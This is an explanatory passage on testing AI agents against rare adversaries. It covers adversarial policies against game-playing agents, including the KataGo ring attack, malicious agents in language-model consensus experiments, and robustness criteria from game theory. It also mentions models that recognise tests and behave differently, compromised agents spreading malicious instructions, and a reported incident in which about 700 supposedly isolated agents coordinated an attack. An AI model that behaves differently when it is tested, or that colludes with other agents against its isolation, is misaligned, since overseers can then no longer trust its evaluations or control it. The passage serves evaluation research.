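Random testing can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, but training took fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues also randomly tested 50 versions of the agent saved at different points in training. Thirty-six never fell in these tests, so the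 researchers could not tell which of those was safest.

### Testing each type separately

An evaluator who controls the counterpart doesn't have to wait for adversaries to appear. They can run some episodes with an always cooperative counterpart and others with an always adversarial one, then weight the two average scores by 1 − ε and ε. For the trusting and verifying agents, this gives the same averages as the equilibrium calculation, 10 − 510ε and 9 − 10ε, which are equal at ε = 0.002. The evaluator can then work out which agent has the higher average for any ε, without running more episodes or knowing ε during the test.

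Testing against each type separately also takes far fewer episodes than sampling from the population. Suppose an agent trusts or verifies with equal probability, whatever type it faces. Running 100 episodes with adversaries and 400 with cooperative counterparts estimates its overall average at ε = 0.001 with a standard error of about 0.035. Reaching the same precision with episodes drawn at random from the population would take about 104,000 episodes. The 100 adversarial episodes also estimate the conditional score against adversaries, with a standard error of 25 points.

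The method assumes that both sides behave in the test as they would in the population, so the two formulas describe fixed policies rather than equilibrium play.

Often nobody knows in advance which cases are dangerous. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested faced no adversary, but it fell when started from certain unknown positions. The researchers trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They then started most test episodes from positions where this network predicted a high risk of failure.

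They used *importance sampling* to recover the natural failure rate, multiplying each result by the situation's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. If adversaries appear in half of all test episodes but in only one in a thousand natural episodes, each adversarial episode gets a weight of 0.002 and each cooperative one a weight of 1.998. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

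With this method, finding one fall took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. However, the predictor can only learn from the failures of earlier versions of the agent. If the finished agent fails in a new way, the search may miss it, and the estimated rate will probably be too low.

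A different approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often a language model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose they keep the tenth of their prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations that produce answers at least as long, and again keep the tenth with the longest answers. The remaining prompts represent the top 1% of the original distribution by answer length. If a tenth of the variations on these prompts produce answers that pass the target length, the probability of passing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They report useful estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, including for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

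This method requires a failure that comes in degrees, such as answers getting gradually longer. An agent in the trust-or-verify game either suffers an attack or does not, so the early rounds have nothing to select on. Uesato and colleagues rejected this family of methods for the same reason. The estimate also depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs with a second language model, and their estimates change considerably when they use a different one. They say their probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often a failure happens in real use.

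### Choosing the adversary

A conditional score describes play against a particular adversary's policy. Different policies can give very different scores.

An adversary that may do anything can make the test useless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an example in which agents have to collect coins together. An unrestricted adversary collected none, so every agent tested with it scored zero, however well trained.

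The same work therefore uses adversaries that must play rationally and cannot just sabotage the game. In the cooperative kitchen game Overcooked, one of these adversaries exposed a real weakness in its partner, which played as if the two would always move around each other clockwise.

A weak adversary makes an agent look safer than it is. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had learned competitive games by playing against one another. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a blocker to beat this runner, with less than 3% of the experience the runner had needed. The new blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of the time because the sight of it lying in contorted positions made the runner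 fall over.

The runner was vulnerable to the adversary because it could see the blocker's position. When Gleave and colleagues hid that position, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. Which version of the runner scored higher therefore depended on whether it was tested against the normal blocker or the adversary.

Superhuman skill does not remove such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, but it is otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs.

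KataGo's results against strong players were therefore a poor guide to its results against this adversary, a much weaker player. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network while training the adversary, which a real opponent might not be able to do. But the attack also worked on other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

Evaluators also have to tune the adversary to each agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defended agents against 432 attackers trained by the same method with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers differed greatly from one agent to the next. Using an attacker tuned against one agent to test all six may make the other five look much safer than they are.

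### When the adversary adapts

In the trust-or-verify game, the adversary's ability to adapt barely changes the comparison between fixed agents. An adversary that knows the agent always verifies will wait, so the verifying agent scores 9 against it instead of −1. The agents' average scores are then equal at ε = 1/510, or about 0.00196, instead of 0.002. Adaptation matters more when an agent has learned to resist one attack and the adversary can look for another.

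Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the adversarial and normal blockers. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the normal blocker's rose to 57%. Weighting these win rates by how often the runner meets each type suggests that retraining reduces its overall losses only if more than roughly a tenth of its opponents are adversaries. This estimate assumes the adversary stays the same. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had against the original. Against a mixture of normal blockers and new adversaries, the retrained runner therefore had no advantage over the original at any ε.

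The new adversary did have to change its method, tripping the runner instead of confusing it. Gleave and colleagues hoped that many more rounds of retraining might eventually cover most attacks.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea and two other defences on KataGo. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and it then won 92% of its games.

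They then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but one new variant of the attack beat it in 90% of games and another in 81%. Training the second variant took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Replacing KataGo's network with one of a different design did not stop the ring attack either.

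Adversarial positions were rare in KataGo's regular training, starting at 0.08% of games and growing to a few tenths of a percent. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the games were against an adversary. Both defences failed against new attacks, so the rarity of adversaries in training cannot fully explain the failures. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the ring without learning the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily.

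### The cost of suspicion

Training an agent against many adversaries can make it too suspicious, a risk that testing avoids because it leaves the policy unchanged. If half of all training episodes in the trust-or-verify game contain an attacker and nobody reweights the episodes to match the attacker's true frequency, trusting earns −245 on average and verifying earns 4, so the agent learns to verify every time. In a population with ε = 0.001, it then earns half a point less per episode than it would by always trusting.

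Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier methods for training robust teams. Methods that treat all teammates as potential adversaries can produce overly cautious play, since an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

Even a warning can do harm. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language-model agents try to agree on a number. Each agent started with its own number and could propose a new one in each of up to 50 rounds. The group succeeded if the honest agents all settled on a number that one of them had started with and at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop.

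With no malicious agents, groups using the model Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time when their instructions did not mention malicious agents. When they were told there might be some, their success rate fell to 59.1%, and agreement took about twice as long.

Weighting by type shows how common malicious agents would have to be for such a warning to be worthwhile. Even if the warning turned certain failure into certain success whenever a malicious agent was present, it would raise the overall success rate only if malicious agents appeared in more than about 14% of groups. This threshold treats every failure as equally bad, so a warning could be worthwhile at a lower frequency if malicious agents did more harm than a failed vote.

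Berdoz and colleagues also added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. One malicious agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups kept running out of time, but they rarely agreed on a wrong number. With four malicious agents, the rules made it easy to run out of time, because stopping took eight of the twelve votes. If the malicious agents withheld theirs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

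The experiment used small models, one malicious strategy and 25 runs per setting. If a group fails in all 25 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%. The malicious agents could not send different messages to different members, though, so a less restricted attacker might do more damage.

### Forecasting from ordinary use

Evaluators can sometimes learn about rare failures from episodes in which nothing goes wrong. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt in a small test, then use the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

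The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest prompts. With each tenfold increase in rarity, the logarithm of the chance of a dangerous answer tends to shrink in magnitude by a constant factor. For example, suppose the chance is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in a thousand. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the chance will be about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

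Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

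The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, but they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. The method can therefore predict rare cases of a known kind, but not the effects of an adversary whose prompts come from a different source.

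Using real conversations makes the test population more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, the limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour.

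Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough. An error that large could turn an expected gain into a loss in the trust-or-verify game. If someone estimated ε at 0.001 when it was really 0.021, the trusting agent would average about −0.7 instead of 9.49.

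Williams and colleagues still recommend separate stress tests for very rare dangers, but their method has an advantage over such tests because models often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in it. An agent that verified only when it suspected a test would score −1 against adversaries in the test and −500 against them elsewhere. Measuring the conditional score accurately therefore requires adversarial episodes that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

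### Several counterparts at once

An average score also does not show whether adversaries arrive one at a time or together. Suppose an agent trusts ten counterparts at once, and each is adversarial with probability 0.001. Their types might be independent, or all ten might share one type, perhaps because they are copies of the same program.

| | Independent types | One shared type |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average total payoff | 94.9 | 94.9 |
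| Chance of at least one adversary | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least four adversaries | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| Chance that all ten are adversaries | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| Chance of no adversary in 100 such groups | 37% | 90% |

The average is the same in both cases because the expected total is the sum of the ten expected payoffs, whether or not the types are related. With a shared type, attacks happen in a tenth as many groups, but the agent loses 5,000 points in each of them.

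Whether players' types are independent or shared matters most when a system can survive a few adversaries but not many. Classical methods for reaching agreement among computers tolerate faulty members as long as they make up less than a third of the group, so a group of ten can tolerate three. Four or more adversaries are almost impossible if types are independent, but they appear once in a thousand groups if the type is shared.

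Shared types also make tests less informative. Ten encounters with copies of one program count as only one draw of a type. A 95% chance of meeting an adversary still requires 2,995 draws, which now take 29,950 encounters.

Even a small chance that the ten counterparts share a type can account for most of the risk that all of them are adversarial. If there is a 1% chance that they share a type, and their types are otherwise independent, the probability that all ten are adversarial is about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³⁰ if the types are always independent. An evaluator who is 99% sure that the types are independent should therefore not rely on 10⁻³⁰.

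Counterparts that start out independent can also become correlated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical methods assume a fixed, known number of faulty members. Among language-model agents, this number can grow while the system is running, as one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others or an attacker corrupts a component that many agents share.

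METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined one attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were meant to stay isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so they probably did not make their decisions independently.

Testing by type can account for correlation between counterparts' types if the evaluator varies the number of adversaries, as Berdoz and colleagues did. With ten counterparts, the evaluator measures the agent's score for each number of adversaries from zero to ten, then weights each score by the probability of that number. If it does not matter which counterparts are adversarial, the same eleven scores can be used for independent types, a shared type or anything in between. Tests with one counterpart at a time cannot provide these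 scores, because an agent that copes well with one adversary may not cope with ten acting together.

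## Which standards protect an agent whatever the adversary's probability?

Maxmin play and minimax regret protect an agent against an adversary of any probability, because neither criterion uses the prior. In the trust-or-verify game, an agent following either one verifies always or almost always. At ε = 0.001, this lowers its payoff by about half a point per episode compared with trusting. Maximizing the average over the worst outcomes is more cautious than maximizing expected payoff, but it still depends on the prior. In larger groups, fault-tolerant equilibria assume a limit on the number of adversaries instead of a probability. Unless noted otherwise, the adversary below always attacks.

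### Best replies to every type

In an ex-post equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply whatever the others' types are, so it requires neither a prior nor players who maximise expected payoff. But such an equilibrium may not exist. In Brown University's example, it would require player 2 to match its action to player 1's type, which player 2 cannot see.

The agent in the trust-or-verify game also cannot tell which type it faces, though it should trust a cooperative counterpart and verify an attacker. If the adversary waited, trusting would be best against both types, but the adversary would then prefer to attack. The game therefore has no ex-post equilibrium at any ε, including zero. If verifying did not lower the agent's payoff, it would be an ex-post equilibrium for the agent to verify and the adversary to wait, but any reduction, however small, rules this out.

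An ex-post equilibrium may not be safe, even where one exists. Suppose verification didn't work, so that a verifying agent lost 501 when attacked. The agent would trust, the adversary would attack, and neither would change its action on learning the other's type. The agent would still lose 500 to every adversary it met.

### The worst case

A *maxmin* policy maximizes the worst expected payoff over everything the counterpart might be or do. The worst payoff is −500 from trusting and −1 from verifying. Any chance of trusting lowers the worst expected payoff, so the maxmin agent always verifies and never gets less than −1. At ε = 0.001, it averages 8.99 per episode, 0.50 less than the 9.49 it would average by trusting. With no adversaries, the difference is 1.

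A maxmin policy exists in every finite game if the agent may randomise, and finding it doesn't require knowing the adversary's goals. It does require a list of what the counterpart might do, and the result can be very sensitive to that list. Suppose the list also includes a saboteur, who behaves well towards an agent that trusts but uses the inspection against an agent that verifies, which then loses 501. The maxmin agent now trusts 49.5% of the time and can guarantee itself only −248, even if the probability of a saboteur is 10⁻³⁰. Maxmin can also fail to rank policies, as in the coin game, where an unrestricted adversary held every agent to zero.

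In *Robust game theory* (2006), Aghassi and Bertsimas base an equilibrium concept, the *robust-optimization equilibrium*, on the same idea. Each player takes the others' strategies as given and maximises its worst-case expected payoff over a set of possible payoffs. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2016) explains that each player also knows the others reason this way. Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that every ex-post equilibrium is a robust-optimization equilibrium, and that a robust-optimization equilibrium exists whenever the game is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded.

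The trust-or-verify game therefore has a robust-optimization equilibrium but no ex-post equilibrium. In this game, the adversary may choose whether to attack. Whatever it does, the agent is never better off facing the adversarial type than the cooperative one, so it plays as if ε, the probability of facing an adversary, were 1. The agent trusts with probability 1/6, and the adversary attacks once in 500 encounters.

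This gives the agent 9.17 on average with cooperative counterparts and 8.98 with adversaries. But the protection depends on the adversary's payoffs. Against a behavioural type that attacks regardless of its payoffs, an agent that trusts one time in six would lose about 84 points per meeting, compared with 1 point for the maxmin agent.

An agent can also be cautious to an intermediate degree. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) studies how equilibria change as the level of uncertainty rises from zero, where players know the payoffs, to one, where the set of possibilities is largest. Similarly, an agent here could consider every ε from 0 up to some limit *u* and maximise its worst average payoff. The worst case is always ε = *u*, so the agent trusts if *u* is below 0.002 and verifies if it is above. It needs only an upper limit on how common adversaries are, which is easier to justify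 than an exact figure.

### Regret

Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951. Regret here is the gap between what the agent gets and what it could have got by knowing the counterpart's type and action. (Interim regret, by contrast, compares the agent's payoff with the best it could expect given its beliefs.)

If the agent trusts with probability *q*, its expected regret is 1 − *q* with a cooperative counterpart and 499*q* with an attacker. The agent minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at *q* = 1/500. Its expected payoff is then 0.998 below the best possible, whichever counterpart it faces.

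If verifying lowers the agent's payoff by *c* when there is no attack and raises it by *L* when there is one, the minimax-regret agent trusts with probability *c*/(*c* + *L*). It trusts more often when an attack would do little damage. A maxmin agent would verify every time, even if *c* were 1 and *L* only 2.

Minimax regret also handles unavoidable harm better than maxmin. Suppose the agent loses 600 to some counterparts whatever it does. Trusting and verifying now have the same worst case, so maxmin no longer ranks one above the other. Under minimax regret, the agent still trusts one time in 500, because no other action would do better against these counterparts and its regret towards them is therefore zero.

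The drawback is that options the agent never uses can change its choice. For example, an agent that cannot randomise verifies. Suppose it gains a reckless option that earns 600 with a cooperative counterpart and −10,000 with an attacker. The largest possible regret becomes 590 for trusting, 591 for verifying and 9,999 for the reckless option. The agent switches to trusting, although the payoffs from trusting and verifying have not changed.

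### The worst one per cent

Another approach is to average the payoff over only the worst outcomes. At ε = 0.001, the worst 1% of a trusting agent's episodes contains one attack for every nine ordinary episodes, so the average is 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 10 = −41. For a verifying agent it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 9 = 8, so the agent verifies.

If the tail is the worst share β of all outcomes and ε is smaller than β, the agent acts as if the adversary's probability were ε/β. With a 1% tail, it treats adversaries as a hundred times more common and starts verifying when ε passes 0.00002, or one in 50,000. At ε = 0.00001 it trusts, and its tail average is 9.49, the same as the ordinary average at ε = 0.001. If ε is at least β, the tail contains only attacks and the criterion gives the same result as maxmin.

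This means that a tail average doesn't protect the agent at every probability. Whoever chooses β decides which adversaries are too rare to matter.

If players care only about the worst 1% of counterparts, their criterion would be an inner risk measure in Tao and Xu's model. Inner risk measures need not be strictly monotonic, so ex-ante and interim equilibrium can still coincide at almost every type under this criterion.

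The table compares the policies at ε = 0.001.

| Criterion | Chance of trusting | Payoff with cooperative type | Payoff with attacker | Average | Effect of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1 | 10 | −500 | 9.49 | verifies above 0.002 |
| Average of worst 1% | 0 | 9 | −1 | 8.99 | verifies above 0.00002 |
| Minimax regret | 1/500 | 9.002 | −1.998 | 8.99 | none |
| Maxmin | 0 | 9 | −1 | 8.99 | none |
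| Robust-optimization equilibrium | 1/6 | 9.17 | −84 | 9.07 | none |

### When a few players may do anything

With many players, a designer may be able to put an upper bound on the number who are adversarial without knowing how likely each one is to be adversarial. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) defines a *k-fault-tolerant* equilibrium, in which each player's action remains a best reply when up to *k* of the others do anything at all, as long as the rest follow the equilibrium. With *k* = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *k* equals the number of other players, each player's action must be at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do.

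In Eliaz's interpretation, a faulty player may be someone who makes a mistake, a malicious agent, or a member of a minority whose preferences nobody knows. He gives the example of an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon, in which Arab voters who preferred Barak stayed at home to punish him. These voters would seem irrational in a model that included only preferences between the two candidates.

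For example, suppose nine inspectors read the same gauge and report it, and all want the official figure to be as close to the truth as possible. The true reading is 20. If the official figure is the average, one faulty report of 110 raises it to 30. An honest inspector who knew this would report −70 to correct it, so telling the truth is not even 1-fault-tolerant. If the official figure is the median, an inspector can never bring the figure closer to the truth by lying, whatever the other eight report.

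Kalai (2023) defines an index *D* such that an equilibrium is *k*-fault-tolerant exactly when *k* is less than *D*. Honest reporting has an index of only 1 under the averaging rule, because a single faulty inspector is enough to stop it from being an equilibrium.

Eliaz also shows which rules for choosing outcomes a designer can implement this way. There must be at least three players, and *k* must be less than *n*/2 − 1, so that one honest player joining all the faulty ones would not create a majority. With ten players, this allows at most three faulty ones. A rule can then be implemented if it meets two conditions. One is a stronger version of a standard condition for implementation in Nash equilibrium. The other, *no veto power*, prevents one player from blocking an outcome that everyone else likes best.

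Fault tolerance ensures that following the plan remains a best reply for an honest player when some others are faulty, but it does not necessarily protect that player's payoff. Under the median rule, telling the truth is still a best reply when five inspectors are faulty, but those five can set the official figure to anything they like. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to *k* players deviate.

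Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, separate the two concerns.

- A profile is ***k*-resilient** if no coalition of up to *k* players can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members.
- It is ***t*-immune** if no group of up to *t* players can lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do.
- It is **(*k*, *t*)-robust** if a coalition of up to *k* still cannot gain when up to *t* further players do anything at all.

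The formal definition of (*k*, *t*)-robustness constrains only the coalition's payoffs, but Abraham and colleagues treat *t*-immunity as the case *k* = 0, so robustness is meant to provide both protections at once. Honest reporting under the median rule is 4-immune but not 5-immune.

*t*-immunity can equivalently be described using hidden types. Nature moves first, picks up to *t* players and changes their payoffs arbitrarily. This resembles Harsanyi's lottery without the probabilities. A designer can also restrict the changes, for instance by assuming that the affected players in a file-sharing network are altruists. Such users exist on the Gnutella network, where, according to studies cited by Abraham and colleagues, almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

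The main application is splitting a secret among *n* players so that any *m* of them can reconstruct it. A selfish player would like to receive the others' pieces without sending its own. The protocol runs in rounds, most of them dummies, and nobody knows in advance which one is real. Suppose a player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, up to 3 if it learns the secret without some of the others, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding a piece helps a player only if the round is real, because otherwise the others notice and stop. If each round is real with probability α, the expected payoff from withholding is at most 3α, so a player can't gain by withholding when α = 1/3.

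*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides by Joseph Halpern, lists how many players it takes to replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves when up to *k* players collude and up to *t* behave unpredictably. If nobody knows the others' payoffs, the number of players *n* must be greater than 3*k* + 3*t*, so ten players can cope with at most three colluding or unpredictable members in total. If payoffs are known and the players can punish anyone they catch deviating, *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* is enough.

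Some games have no equilibrium that meets these standards, however many players there are or however small *k* is. The prisoner's dilemma has no 2-resilient equilibrium, since mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium and both players would gain by cooperating instead. In the trust-or-verify game, the agent would need an action that is best whatever its single counterpart does, and no such action exists. Fault tolerance helps when honest players can outnumber the adversaries, which is impossible when there are only two players and one is adversarial.

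### What malicious players do to everyone else

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice*. It compares the total cost to ordinary players in the worst equilibrium when malicious players are present to the same cost when they are absent.

In their game, each computer's owner either installs antivirus software at a cost of 1 or risks infection. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through connected computers that lack the software, and each owner whose computer is infected loses *L*. Malicious owners pretend to have installed the software.

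Moscibroda and colleagues use a grid, but the arithmetic is easier on a ring. Suppose the ring has 10,100 computers and *L* is 101. A computer in an unprotected stretch of *k* computers expects to lose *k*/100, so its owner accepts the risk if *k* is at most 100. In the worst evenly spaced equilibrium, a single protected computer separates each stretch of 100 from the next, and everyone's expected cost is 1.

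Now suppose ten neighbouring barriers, about one computer in a thousand, are fakes. Eleven stretches merge into a single stretch of 1,110 computers, and the honest owners in it expect to lose 11.1 each instead of 1. The total cost to honest owners rises from 10,100 to 21,200, so the price of malice on this ring is about 2.1.

The honest owners in this calculation don't suspect that any barriers are fake. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider owners who know how many barriers are fake but not which ones, and who minimise their worst possible cost. On the ring, each owner must allow for the ten nearest barriers being fake, so the unprotected stretches shrink to about eight computers. Even if the ten fakes are next to each other, the total cost is only about 1,900.

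Honest owners are therefore far better off than they were in the worst equilibrium without malice. Selfish owners normally install too little antivirus software because they ignore the protection it gives their neighbours. Fear makes up for this by leading them to install more, an effect Moscibroda and colleagues call the *Fear Factor*. Since all the benefit comes from the fear rather than the fakes themselves, a subsidy for antivirus software could presumably achieve the same.

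*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives each player a probability of being malicious instead of fixing the number of malicious players. Ordinary players choose routes to minimise their own expected delay, while malicious players try to maximise the average delay of the ordinary ones. Such games may have no equilibrium in which no player randomises, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. This holds even if only one player might be malicious.

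Even a very small probability of malice can remove every equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose a driver must take one of two identical roads. A second driver normally uses a private road, but with probability *p* is malicious and tries to take the same road as the first. However small *p* is, the first driver prefers the road that the malicious type does not plan to use, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. A rare adversary does not have this effect on the agent in the trust-or-verify game, because trusting is better by a clear margin when ε is small.

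Gairing also shows that malicious types can improve the worst equilibrium. In one example, two drivers each choose between a short route on their own road and a long route on the other's road plus an extra stretch. Each section takes one minute per car on it. If both take the short route, each trip lasts 1 minute. If both take the long route, each trip lasts 2 minutes, but neither driver saves time by switching to the short route, because the other is using their road.

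Suppose each driver is malicious with probability 0.001. A malicious driver would stay on their own road to obstruct someone taking the long route. The long route then takes 2.001 minutes on average and the short one 1.999. This breaks the tie that the bad equilibrium depended on, so both ordinary drivers switch to the short route. Malicious drivers then take the long route to obstruct them, but an ordinary driver's expected trip is still only 1.001 minutes.

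### Should an agent ignore probabilities?

A Bayesian would object that maxmin is wasteful. If one counterpart in a million is an attacker, a maxmin agent gives up 1 point in each of about a million episodes to save 499 points once. The number of points given up per attack grows without limit as ε shrinks, and the saboteur example shows that an even less likely danger can make the agent drop a sensible precaution.

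The Bayesian can add that large losses already count in full. If −500 understates the damage from an attack, the modeler should correct it, and the agent will verify if the corrected loss is large enough. Someone who accepts that an attack is exactly 500 times as bad as the stated gain from trusting is good, and that ε is 0.001, but still insists on verifying, seems to contradict themselves.

Agents that ignore the prior arguably still use one, without having to defend it. A result by Abraham Wald implies that, in finite problems, any policy that no other policy beats in every case is optimal for some prior. The maxmin agent acts as if the probability of an attacker were at least 1/500, and the minimax-regret agent's mixture is optimal only if that probability is exactly 1/500.

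One reply is that the agent's actual prior may be wrong. If the agent estimates ε = 0.001 and the true value is more than twice that, trusting is the wrong choice, and nobody can measure the frequency of a new kind of adversary that precisely. Trusting an attacker also loses the agent 499 points, while verifying unnecessarily loses only 1.

A Bayesian can include doubt about ε in the prior. An agent that is 95% sure that ε is 0.001, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 0.03, should use the average, 0.00245, and verify. So this doubt does not by itself require a different criterion. The case for a standard that holds at any probability is more convincing when several parties have to rely on the same system and disagree about the risk, because no single prior could satisfy them all. Eliaz wants the equilibrium to hold for any beliefs because a planner would otherwise have to know what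 each player believes about the faulty ones.

It also matters whether the agent can recover from a loss. Suppose a successful attack loses the agent 500 points and ends its work permanently. With at least 55 episodes left, the agent should verify at ε = 0.001, since trusting would put more than 500 points of future payoff at risk. This is an ordinary expected-payoff calculation, so the Bayesian is right to count the future loss in the payoffs, but a payoff table based on single episodes would omit it.

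If losses have no upper limit, arbitrarily improbable disasters can dominate a Bayesian's expected payoff or leave it undefined. Expected payoff then becomes as sensitive to remote possibilities as maxmin is. Robust-optimization equilibrium doesn't avoid this problem, because its existence theorem also requires bounded payoffs. Tail averages don't help either, because the unlimited losses are in the tail.

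ε may also vary, because adversaries may decide when to appear. If an agent always trusts, every attack earns 5, which attracts more adversaries. If appearing does not reduce their payoff, their numbers grow until the probability of an attack reaches the 0.002 threshold and the agent starts to verify. In equilibrium, the agent trusts one time in six, attackers gain nothing on average, and the agent earns 8.98 instead of the 9.49 it expected at ε = 0.001. The robust-optimization equilibrium prescribes the same behaviour without using ε.

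A Bayesian can model the adversary's decision to appear as another move in the game, so this is an argument against treating ε as fixed, not against maximizing expected payoff. The agent also has a reason to make its policy visible. An agent that can prove it always verifies deters adversaries who respond to incentives, and earns 9. One that can prove it trusts slightly less than one time in six also deters them, and earns almost 9.17. But this second agent would still lose about 84 points, on average, to an attacker that doesn't care about being caught.
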